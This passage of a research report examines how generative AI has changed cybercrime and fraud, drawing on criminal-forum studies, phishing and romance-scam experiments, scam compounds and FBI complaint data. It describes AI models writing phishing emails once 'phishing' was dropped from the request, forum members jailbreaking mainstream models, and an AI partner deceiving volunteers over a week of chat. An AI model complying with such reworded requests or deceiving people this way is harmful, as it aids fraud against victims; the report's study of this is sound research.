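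EvilTokens helped with a later part of the script. According to Greig, its AI tools analysed the inboxes that customers had broken into and looked for the best way to make money from them. In a company's inbox, this might mean finding an unpaid invoice that a criminal could imitate. EvilTokens cost more than twice as much per month as Outsider, even before the joining fee. Criminals may value help with making money more than help with fake pages, but the higher price could also be because EvilTokens targeted businesses, which have more to steal.

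Such a tool can find a payment worth stealing, but the criminal still needs an account to receive it. If AI makes each theft larger, though, total losses can grow even when the number of mules limits how many crimes are completed. In the example above, 100 transfers of $5,000 are worth ten times as much as 100 transfers of $500, at least until banks notice the larger sums.

### Ransomware

Ransomware shows what can happen when collecting the money becomes easier. The software locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key, and many gangs also threaten to publish stolen data. The victim pays the attacker directly in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. So the attacker does not need a mule to receive the money or another buyer for the data.

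A criminal paid in cryptocurrency may still need help to turn a large amount of it into ordinary money without being traced. But he can look for that help after the payment, whereas a stolen card or password may stop working within hours.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by about 12% between those years, from 2,825 to 3,156. These complaints cover only a fraction of attacks, mostly on American victims, so dividing worldwide payments by the number of complaints would not give the average ransom.

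More attacks and lower payments would be consistent with saturation, especially if repeated attacks had persuaded companies to keep better backups and refuse to pay. But 2024 was also the year the British-led Operation Cronos took control of the systems of LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups. Losing a major gang could reduce payments even if the remaining attackers faced no more competition than before.

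Cryptocurrency made it easier for ransomware gangs to collect payment, but somebody still had to break into the victim's network, although gangs such as LockBit supplied the software to partners who did this. Phishing services made it easy to steal passwords but left cashing out hard. An AI system that helped people break into networks could therefore increase completed crimes more in ransomware than in password theft, because cashing out is less of an obstacle in ransomware.

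### Low earnings and heavy losses

Even when average earnings are low, thousands of phishing offenders can together cost victims a great deal, as LabHost's customers did. A low average can also include a few high earners. An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012) describes cybercrime as a "low-profit struggle" for most of those involved, with a small number of successful exceptions.

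The damage also exceeds what offenders take. Victims spend time replacing cards and recovering accounts, and everyone else puts up with passwords, warnings and security checks. Florêncio and Herley (2012) estimated that phishers earn little, but argued that the true measure of the problem is the harm to users, and that misinformed newcomers cause more harm than they earn.

In the earlier example, an easier kit raised the number of phishers from 80 to 90 and reduced daily theft from $1,600 to $900. Suppose each phisher also causes $100 a day in wasted time and security costs. Those costs rise from $8,000 to $9,000, so the total harm rises from $9,600 to $9,900 even though theft falls. If each phisher caused only $50 a day in these costs, the total would fall. Whether easier phishing harms the public more therefore depends on costs that statistics on stolen money leave out.

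Phishers can harm victims even if they quit early. One who gives up after two months of low earnings may already have collected hundreds of passwords, and the operator of a free kit may have kept copies of them. If AI attracts beginners who earn little and soon stop, the harm can continue for as long as others replace them.

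## Generative AI on criminal forums, 2022 to early 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a beginner could already rent a denial-of-service attack for a few dollars or a set of fake bank pages for a monthly fee. A chatbot that wrote code or explained a technique therefore competed with cheap alternatives. Its uplift is how much it improves what a person can do compared with the baseline, which is the best help they would otherwise use, such as web searches, ready-made kits or paid services.

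Criminal forums show some of what offenders thought of generative AI, because members advertise software, ask for advice and complain when something doesn't work. Hughes and colleagues searched for discussion of AI in CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Sundriyal and colleagues did the same in the fraud communities on Dread.

### Two scenarios

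Hughes and colleagues began with a maximal and a minimal case for what AI might do to cybercrime. In the maximal case, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after the animated series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents do the work of a whole criminal group. Sellers offer them as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person can run for a passive income. Even then, the researchers expect some human work to remain, because the tools would be unreliable and police and technology companies would keep disrupting them. Rival operators would also compete for the same servers and infected machines.

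The minimal case is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it, with little attention to the code. In this scenario, experienced programmers become somewhat more productive. Some beginners also enter the market and fill it with fragile products that they don't understand and can't repair. The business of cybercrime otherwise stays much the same.

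A gang in a box would help an offender with every step of a crime script, including the steps that now require partners. Vibercrime increases only the share of people who can do the programming, so it leads to more completed crimes only where programming was keeping people out.

### How the researchers searched CrimeBB

The search terms included product names such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude" and common words such as "prompt" and "model". They matched 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. A whole thread was included if one post matched, so many threads had little to do with AI.

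Hughes and colleagues then used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI, and none of those 11 ever attracted more than 100 threads in a month. These counts are too low, because the model failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic when the researchers checked six boards devoted to AI on one site.

Most of the findings come from reading 3,203 threads. The researchers chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and used a language model to select the other 2,603 as related to coding or hacking with AI. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

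The language model's labels don't show how many criminals use AI or how many beginners it helped. The model labelled 97.3% of all the threads "other" and 106 threads as ones where people said AI had helped them past a barrier. But about a fifth of the threads it selected were irrelevant, and its narrower labels, including the one for overcoming a barrier, were almost always wrong. The model's selection also missed common uses of AI that appeared in the random sample.

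### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots for criminals, and WormGPT became the best known. The sellers claimed to have removed the safeguards from a language model, and often to have retrained it on hacking material. Forum members showed plenty of interest, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who tried the chatbots reported that the code didn't work unless an expert guided and corrected it. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots successfully, either to learn or to build a working tool.

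The apparent developers of one much-publicised chatbot soon took it off the market. They wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT itself (wording requests to get around its safeguards). The developers were complaining about hostile press coverage, so they had a reason to play down their product, but experienced forum members had already reached the same conclusion.

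Interest in these products declined after early 2024 as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review by the security company ReliaQuest, also finds that most criminals would rather misuse existing models than build their own, because misuse is cheaper, faster and more reliable.

Sellers have kept trying to market uncensored chatbots to criminals. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes one on the dark web that researchers first identified in 2025. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Luciferus, a subscription service that can generate malware. Another service, MessiahGPT, costs eight dollars a month, according to the Russian news report *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026). That is far less than phishing services such as Outsider charge, which would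 make sense if customers could get much the same chatbot elsewhere.

Adverts for AI tools may have risen sharply in early 2026. The security company Halcyon counted 1,486 in February, up from 38 in December, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). Halcyon monitored Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five markets, some of which may not be in CrimeBB. But one seller can post the same advert many times, and the count doesn't include buyers. The adverts are evidence that sellers expected demand, as they did for WormGPT.

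### Why programmers gained more than beginners

Forum members who could already program often found mainstream chatbots useful. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts to list his emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the success stories came from day jobs and hobby projects. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. Chatbots mainly replaced cheat sheets and web searches for error messages, and programmers used some of the time they saved to check the code.

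Beginners gained less because they couldn't tell which part of a program had failed, or describe the fault well enough for the chatbot to fix it. Cornish explained criminal skill by borrowing the distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how", which applies here because the chatbot supplied the code but the user still needed practice to test and repair it. When one member posted a tutorial on disguising malware with the AI model DeepSeek, another joked that a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour if criminals now worked like this.

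This evidence has a bias that is hard to remove. Technical skill brings status on hacking forums, so an experienced programmer who tells beginners to learn to code first is also defending his status. Hughes and colleagues describe members trying to fit AI into a culture that prizes skill, for example by arguing that only a real hacker can use it well. Beginners who got what they needed from the chatbot also had less reason to post than those who got stuck.

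Programmers' reports of their own gains may be wrong too. In a trial that Hughes and colleagues cite, AI tools made software developers 19% slower in early 2025, although the developers expected to work faster. Novices may also gain more than the forum posts suggest, judging by a controlled trial run by RAND, an American research organisation. The forums are reasonable evidence that chatbots did not turn large numbers of beginners into capable malware writers before 2026, but weak evidence about the size of the gap between beginners and experienced programmers.

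### Ready-made code and the appeal of a community

Hughes and colleagues think easier programming would have changed little, because a lack of coding skill did not limit most cybercrime. Ready-made scripts, website templates and exploits circulate on the forums, and sellers often give a tool away once it becomes less effective. A beginner can usually do better with a script others have tested than with new code from a chatbot. The harder work is managing customers, cashing out, and keeping servers and accounts running while companies and police try to shut them down.

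The markets for booters and phishing kits support this argument, since both attracted thousands of customers who never had to write any code. But in both cases someone had already packaged the crime for sale. An intruder in a company's network has to deal with systems that no kit was designed for, and the supply of people who can do that may still be small. Forums full of petty fraud and spam provide little evidence about how many such people there are.

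The researchers also doubt that a chatbot can replace a forum as a way into crime. Newcomers wanted company and a sense of belonging as much as knowledge, as social learning theory would predict. Members were irritated when people posted chatbot-written explanations to improve their reputations, and many disliked the AI features that some forum owners added to revive interest. The excitement about criminal chatbots was also partly social. Members shared their chatbot conversations and speculated about what might come next, much as earlier beginners had bought hacking equipment to feel part of the scene.

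However, the archive includes only people who chose to join a forum or chat channel, so it would miss anyone who learned from a chatbot alone and never looked for other offenders. The study therefore cannot measure how many people no longer need a community, though it shows that many newcomers still want one.

### Spam, fake accounts and romance scams

AI made more difference to schemes that earn a little from each of many pages, accounts or victims. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that attract advertising money, to make automated social media accounts seem human, and to write e-books for sale. Romance scammers, and people who sell sexual conversations while posing as someone else, used it to write messages, create pictures and clone voices. They had relied on automation and stock material for years, so they could add AI to their existing methods.

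These schemes still took a lot of work. Website owners edited AI articles to stop Google from ranking them lower, and people who ran fake accounts increased their activity gradually to avoid a ban. The schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

Some of the schemes also showed signs of saturation. Spammers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking visitors from their sites, and they produced more pages because each earned less. This resembles Herley and Florêncio's fishing fleet, which works harder for the same catch. Romance scammers believed that some potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, and that others had become wary of anything that seemed automated. A few moved to longer, more personal conversations with fewer people, for which they could charge more. The spammers' and scammers' explanations for their falling income are guesses, but the fall itself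 would discourage newcomers from staying.

### What safeguards did

Hughes and colleagues doubt much of what the AI industry says about its products, but they conclude that its safeguards had a real effect. Jailbreaking was fairly easy at first, but from late 2024 forum members struggled to find a method that worked for more than a week. Many turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. These models were slower and less capable than mainstream ones and needed expensive hardware.

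The trade in faked nude pictures of real people is another sign that safeguards had some effect. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a picture or $75 for 90. Customers would have had little reason to pay if ordinary image generators had produced such pictures on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices to measure how well safeguards work. Rising prices could mean that the skill barrier was rising, although demand and competition between sellers would also affect prices.

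Safeguards are a greater obstacle to beginners than to experienced programmers, who can split a criminal project into ordinary tasks without needing a jailbreak. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the safeguards rather than limits on what AI can do for beginners. If so, the gap could narrow as open-weight models improve.

### Where people on Dread discuss AI

Sundriyal and colleagues looked at which steps of a fraud people connect with AI. They searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments for 32 expressions, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT". At least one expression appeared in 1,102 posts and comments (0.30%).

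| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools (hacking) | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community produced 62% of the mentions. After ChatGPT's release, monthly mentions rose roughly twentyfold across all nine communities and nearly eightyfold in the hacking community. Posts about AI attracted no more replies than other posts in the hacking community, but in the communities for stolen cards they attracted a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues infer that AI had become routine for hackers but was still a novelty for card thieves. Criminal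 chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT came up only 109 times.

The last two stages had only eight mentions of AI between them, but their communities are also small. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the other fraud communities outside hacking, there would have been about 25 mentions, so there is a shortfall, but it is smaller than it looks from the raw counts. Sundriyal and colleagues also report that AI first came up 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the bank fraud community and 27 months after it in the laundering community. They treat these delays as a preliminary estimate of how long a new technology takes to reach the last stages of a fraud. But with only three mentions in one community and five in the other, the date of the first mention depends largely on chance.

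The shortage of AI talk among launderers is the more informative of the two. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, so members were willing to discuss their work in detail, yet they hardly mentioned AI. That fits the view that cashing out depends on bank accounts and trustworthy partners, which a chatbot can't provide. But Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this is a lasting limit, a delay, or just the way launderers talk on a forum outsiders can read.

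The overall figure of 0.30% is probably too low. The researchers did not search for "AI" on its own, so they would have missed a post that recommended "using AI" to pass an identity check. But a post that mentions ChatGPT may only be making fun of it.

### What offenders don't post

People may talk less about a tool because they gave up on it or because it became ordinary, and readers can't tell which from a count of mentions alone, like the one for Dread. Discussion of criminal chatbots fell after early 2024, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. Discussion of automated article-writing also fell after an early peak, but Hughes and colleagues suggest, from reading the threads, that the methods had started to work and people no longer needed advice.

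Successful offenders also have good reason to keep quiet. The security company Sophos warns that the loudest enthusiasts and critics dominate forum discussion, while others may be testing AI privately (reported in Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*). CrimeBB covers places that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and most organised crime.

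Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were giving criminals large gains, someone would be selling guides and tools based on it, and this trade would show up on the forums. Booters and phishing kits spread this way. The argument is weaker for AI, because criminals can subscribe to the same products as everyone else instead of buying from a specialist seller. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

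Records of real attacks include offenders who never post on forums. Sophos's research team, sophosxops, wrote that the company's 2026 review of more than 600 incidents found no "AI-driven sea change". Attackers mostly kept to methods that already worked. But investigators can't always tell whether AI helped to write a script or an email, so the review is better evidence that methods had not changed than that attackers weren't using AI.

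### Changes during 2026

In a revised version of their study, Hughes and colleagues added posts up to 10 July 2026 and read a further sample of 575 threads. From January, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for programming on a large scale, as software companies were doing. They used it mostly for the ordinary code any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Other members announced programs they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them, as one would expect if coding had become easier but finding customers had not.

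The AI agents that members discussed mostly did dull administrative work or ran fake accounts. These uses are modest, but running a booter is tedious, so they could help its operators more than a better coding assistant would.

Criminals now also pay for skill in using AI. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists, including adverts for people who write prompts. Some malware writers fear that AI tools will take away their customers. If both trends continue, a would-be offender will need less help from programmers but may still have to find someone who can use AI well.

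Security companies mostly describe AI as making existing offenders faster. In July, Sophos (2026) reported that attackers were developing and testing familiar techniques much more quickly. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals use AI to speed up routine tasks and have not taken up fully autonomous hacking as expected. Rapid7's finding is more persuasive because these companies sell protection against attacks and gain little by playing down the threat. Neither forum study covers the break-ins with AI agents reported since September 2026.

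AI could also affect who wants to offend. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the CrimeBB research, describes forum members who fear that AI will cost them their day jobs in IT, and says this could push them and others further into crime. In the first half of 2026, members reported falling prices and less freelance work. Programmers who turned to crime for this reason would increase the number of people willing to offend, and they would already have the skills that seem to make AI most useful. The evidence so far shows worry and lost income, but nobody has counted how many have turned to crime as a result.

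## AI-written and AI-voiced scams

The romance scammers on criminal forums used AI for work they already knew how to do. Most fraud, like theirs, takes more labour than technical skill. An offender has to find possible victims, write to them, calm their doubts and keep the conversation going until they pay. AI could make each message more convincing, let one offender hold more conversations, or supply languages and voices that the offender lacks. More convincing messages make each attempt more likely to succeed, and more conversations mean more attempts, so fraud can grow without new offenders. A new language can also let people commit frauds they could not have attempted before.

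### Phishing emails

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) predicted that once AI could research victims automatically, a personalised phishing email would take about as little time as a mass-produced one. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built such a system for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They tested it on 101 people from universities and nearby areas, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails.

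The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Of those who received lightly edited spam, 12% clicked on a link. The click rate was 54% both for emails written by human experts and for emails that the AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself. It was 56% when a person checked the AI's work and corrected it where necessary.

The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering research work that would suit almost any student or academic. The trial therefore found that personalised AI emails did as well as one good general email. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a fairly large difference.

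AI saved a great deal of time. When the researchers investigated a target and wrote a personal email by hand, it took them about 34 minutes. The AI system did the same work for about four cents. To estimate a phisher's earnings, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. The average takings per email are then:

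**0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73**

This figure is the same for the experts' email and the AI's, because people clicked on both equally often. But the estimate allows half an hour for each expert email and one minute for each AI email. Compared with what a phisher could earn in an ordinary job at average Russian wages, the expert ends up about $2 an hour behind and the AI user about $95 an hour ahead, entirely because the AI user sends more emails.

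Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the work that follows a click. Sixty AI emails would get about 32 clicks. If each click took ten minutes of human work, following them up would take more than five hours, and the AI user's gain would fall from $95 an hour to about $10.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a later test in which 108 older volunteers in California each received one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the test doesn't show that AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

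People who click also don't necessarily lose money. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, said that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The bank was the capable guardian, and better writing by the scammer would not necessarily have changed its decision.

AI companies' safeguards offered limited protection in these studies. Heiding and Lermen found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least willing to write phishing emails, while the other four models each complied with at least one simple type of request at least 70% of the time. In the 2024 study, most models helped once "phishing email" was replaced with "email". A good phishing email looks like a legitimate one, so a model that refused to write either would be of little use to honest customers.

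### A week of conversation with an AI

Many scams need weeks of conversation, which a test of single emails can't assess. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer courts or befriends someone by text and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed a plan based on scammers' manuals, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%, a difference of about six people. Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for trust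 and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

Some of this gap may come from the study's design. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they lacked a professional scammer's experience. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, using different excuses, and one app may have been more appealing. Volunteers also had to keep talking, whereas many real targets stop replying within the first few messages.

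Even so, the AI kept up a friendship for a week without being detected, using models much weaker than those available by late 2026. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. It could also mean that people notice the signs but don't act on them until someone gives them a reason to be suspicious, in which case warnings might help.

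Gressel and colleagues ran three automatic moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. None detected the scam, because its early weeks consist of friendly chat. The tools flagged a few conversations, but only because they misclassified harmless remarks. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange may be the first guardian able to notice anything suspicious.

### Which victims are worth pursuing

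Scammers who send emails promising a share of a fortune have often said they were writing from Nigeria, although the country's name alone warns many readers of a scam. On one website that catalogues such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that putting people off is useful to the scammer. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that takes hours of work. A crude story discourages people who would ask questions for a week and then refuse to pay.

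In simplified form, a scammer should continue with someone who replies if:

**chance of payment × amount paid > cost of the conversation**

Suppose that a million people receive a crude email and 1,000 of them reply, of whom 30 eventually pay $2,000 each. A more plausible email would bring 20,000 replies and 60 payments. If each conversation costs $20 in labour, the plausible email is ruinous. If an AI system can hold each conversation for 20 cents, it becomes the better choice:

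| | Crude email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| People who pay $2,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Profit at $20 per conversation | $40,000 | −$280,000 |
| Profit at $0.20 per conversation | $59,800 | $116,000 |

The 19,000 extra replies bring in another $60,000, or about $3 each. That does not cover $20 of labour per reply, but it does cover 20 cents of computing. In this example, the lower cost of conversation doubles the number of victims even though the scammer is no more persuasive.

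AI also makes poorer people worth pursuing. A scammer who spends $20 on a conversation with someone who can pay only $100 needs at least a 20% chance of success to break even. If AI cuts the cost to 20 cents, he needs only a 0.2% chance. Scammers would therefore target more often the sceptical people and people with little money whom the cost of labour used to protect.

Herley also showed why scammers find it hard to choose their victims in advance. When suitable victims are rare, a scammer has to guess very accurately who they are, but he has few past successes to learn from. In one of Herley's examples, when the share of people worth attacking falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number of victims the scammer finds falls by a factor of almost 24. Guessing matters less if AI can hold conversations cheaply, because the scammer can talk to everyone who replies and see who responds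 well.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may have sent most of the Nigerian ones because the format was familiar and they could not afford anything better. That is a fair criticism of his explanation for the emails, but labour costs would still affect which victims scammers choose even if that explanation were wrong. A more serious limit on the example is that a scammer who can collect only 30 payments gains nothing from finding 60 willing victims.

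### Scam compounds

Crime syndicates run many romance-baiting scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write to victims. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking.

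In one syndicate's division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff looked for victims and built up their trust. The other 13% persuaded victims to invest, which was the final stage, or worked in management, technology and money laundering. The junior workers needed little skill because the syndicate gave them training and scripts to copy and paste. One worker said a ready-made fake investment website cost a little over $200. The syndicates had already got round the skill barrier by dividing up the work, as Cornish's account of crime scripts would predict.

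All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to improve their writing, draft replies and translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. A few scam compounds were testing systems that let one worker hold several conversations at once. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivors' networks and their own contacts, so the results may not represent every compound.

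With AI translation, a syndicate that once needed Italian speakers to defraud Italians can assign the work to anyone it holds captive. It gains a new market and a larger pool of people to exploit. The number of people who choose to commit fraud stays the same, because the captive workers did not choose the crime.

The insiders had not seen AI take over the whole task of building trust. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. The 20-cent conversation in the example above was therefore not yet available to them, at least for a courtship that lasts weeks. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids to change this, since a syndicate that uses AI needs fewer workers and has a smaller physical presence for police to find.

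If AI only replaced coerced workers, fraud might not increase, and fewer people would suffer in scam compounds. Syndicates could instead keep their workers and use AI to let each one reach more victims. In both cases the same criminals remain in charge, so a rise in fraud would come from more attempts or a higher success rate rather than from more people taking up fraud.

New offenders could enter if they no longer needed a compound. Running one takes buildings, guards, hundreds of workers and protection from local officials. These requirements keep out far more people than a lack of technical knowledge does. A small group with a cheap AI system could do without most of them. It would still need people for the final stage, which syndicates entrust only to their most skilled staff because a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. If AI produced five times as many trusting victims, the number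 of scams completed could be limited by the supply of these specialists and of people to launder the money.

### Complaints that mention AI

The experiments suggest that AI could increase fraud, but only crime figures can show whether it has. In 2025 the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime for the FBI, began recording whether complaints involved AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 such complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

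| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Romance fraud | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Phishing | 803 | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3m | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Much of the romance baiting run from scam compounds counts as investment fraud.

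The count probably misses most frauds in which criminals used AI. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the FBI says many do not. Every recent insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed reported using ChatGPT daily, yet complaints that mention AI account for only 2% of losses to romance fraud and 7% of losses to investment fraud. The count may also include some frauds in which AI played no part in the deception, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

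Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not show how many AI caused. Suppose a scammer who used to defraud ten people a year starts using AI for every message and defrauds twelve. All twelve frauds involve AI, but AI caused only two of them.

An effect of AI might show up in total losses even if victims can't see it. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. They then rose by between 21% and 33% in each of the next three years, including a 26% rise to $20.9 billion in 2025. These figures show no sudden acceleration, but they don't rule out an effect, because percentage growth tends to slow as the total gets larger.

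The types of crime that grew are not clear evidence of AI's influence either. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints of investment fraud rose by 79% in 2025, credit card and cheque fraud by 61%, and romance fraud by 34%. Investment and romance scams depend on long conversations, but most card fraud does not, so AI making long conversations easier cannot explain the pattern by itself.

If AI made less profitable victims worth pursuing, there should be more victims and a lower average loss. Complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 while losses rose by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. Competition between scammers could also lower the average, as could more complaints from people who lost small sums. But among people aged 60 and over, the average loss to investment fraud of all kinds rose slightly.

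British figures have similar limits. Unlike complaint data, the Crime Survey for England and Wales includes fraud that victims never reported, because it asks a sample of people about their experiences. But victims still can't tell an interviewer whether a person or a machine wrote to them. UK Finance's count of unauthorised fraud leaves out scams in which victims send the money themselves, as happens in many romance scams. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of £106 million for the annual cost of romance fraud in the UK.

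### Cloned voices

Voice cloning can make a stranger sound like the victim's grandson. Extra labour can't do this, although it can produce more messages. Cloning is therefore useful for distress scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money. The FBI attributes just over $5 million of losses in 2025 to distress scams that victims linked to AI.

This figure may be more complete than the count for written scams, because a victim who later finds the grandson safe at home has good reason to suspect a fake voice. But some victims may blame AI when the caller was an ordinary impostor who cried and mumbled, as callers did before voice cloning. If the figure is roughly right, cloned voices cause a very small part of reported losses, despite the publicity they receive.

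Voice experiments have the same limitation as email experiments. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played the openings of simulated scam calls to online volunteers, who knew that some of the voices were human and some synthetic. Such a test can measure how well people recognise an AI voice when they are listening for one, but not how many would believe a caller posing as a frightened relative, or how many would pay.

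Offenders may also use fake faces and voices to support a scam conducted mostly in writing. Gressel and colleagues report that scam compounds routinely use face-swapping software in short video calls to reassure victims that the person they have been writing to is real. Better fakes could therefore increase losses to investment fraud, which counts of distress scams would not include.

### Crime reports before and after ChatGPT

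Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change in online crime after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used an interrupted time series, the method that researchers applied to booter takedowns:

**reports per week = constant + trend + jump at release + change in trend afterwards**

Their first dataset came from AbuseIPDB, a website where network managers report internet addresses used to attack or otherwise abuse their systems. It covered 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023. Reports jumped by an estimated 1.12 million a week, to about a quarter above the number expected from the earlier trend. The trend itself did not change significantly.

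The other set contained 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams on the website Chainabuse, from January 2021 to October 2023. Weekly reports jumped by 722, to roughly three-quarters above the earlier trend, and then grew faster than before. When Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and the similarity between consecutive weeks, the jump remained but became very uncertain, with a plausible range of 58 to 1,342 reports a week. The faster growth was no longer statistically significant.

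These results show that reports increased around the time of ChatGPT's release, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the increase. The study had no comparison series, such as a type of crime that a chatbot could not help with, so its estimate of AI's effect includes any other change around that date. The large cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt less than three weeks earlier, which might have affected both the number of scams and people's readiness to report them. Reports also rise when more people learn about a reporting website. Luu and Samuel warn that their data can't account for every other influence.

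The timing is also hard to explain. Criminals needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, and forum members spent much of 2023 complaining that AI-written code did not work. A gradual rise would be easier to attribute to AI than an immediate jump of a million reports a week. Many of those reports also concern automated traffic, which can include harmless activity such as copying public web pages. One offender can also use thousands of addresses.

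Comparing languages would be a better test. Scammers who wrote fluent English were common long before ChatGPT, but few could write convincing Finnish. If AI removed that barrier, scams against Finnish speakers should have risen further above their earlier trend since 2022 than scams against English speakers have.

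## The UK government's test of AI advice for fraud

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked AI systems for help with three kinds of fraud and graded the answers. Such tests offer an alternative to crime figures, which don't isolate the effect of AI from everything else that changes from year to year.

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, 2025). The next month, the Alan Turing Institute published a report urging AISI to make fraud an immediate priority for testing (UKAuthority, *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*). AISI also works on AI-generated sexual abuse images of children and has published a safety protocol on them with the charity Thorn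 (AISI, *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, 2025).

In AISI's first criminal misuse tests, researchers sent a model a single request, and another model graded the reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) acknowledges that these tests measured only whether a model complied. It sets the harder goal of finding where AI adds significantly to what criminals can already do with "internet or darkweb use". Mai and colleagues published the institute's fuller test of fraud in February 2026.

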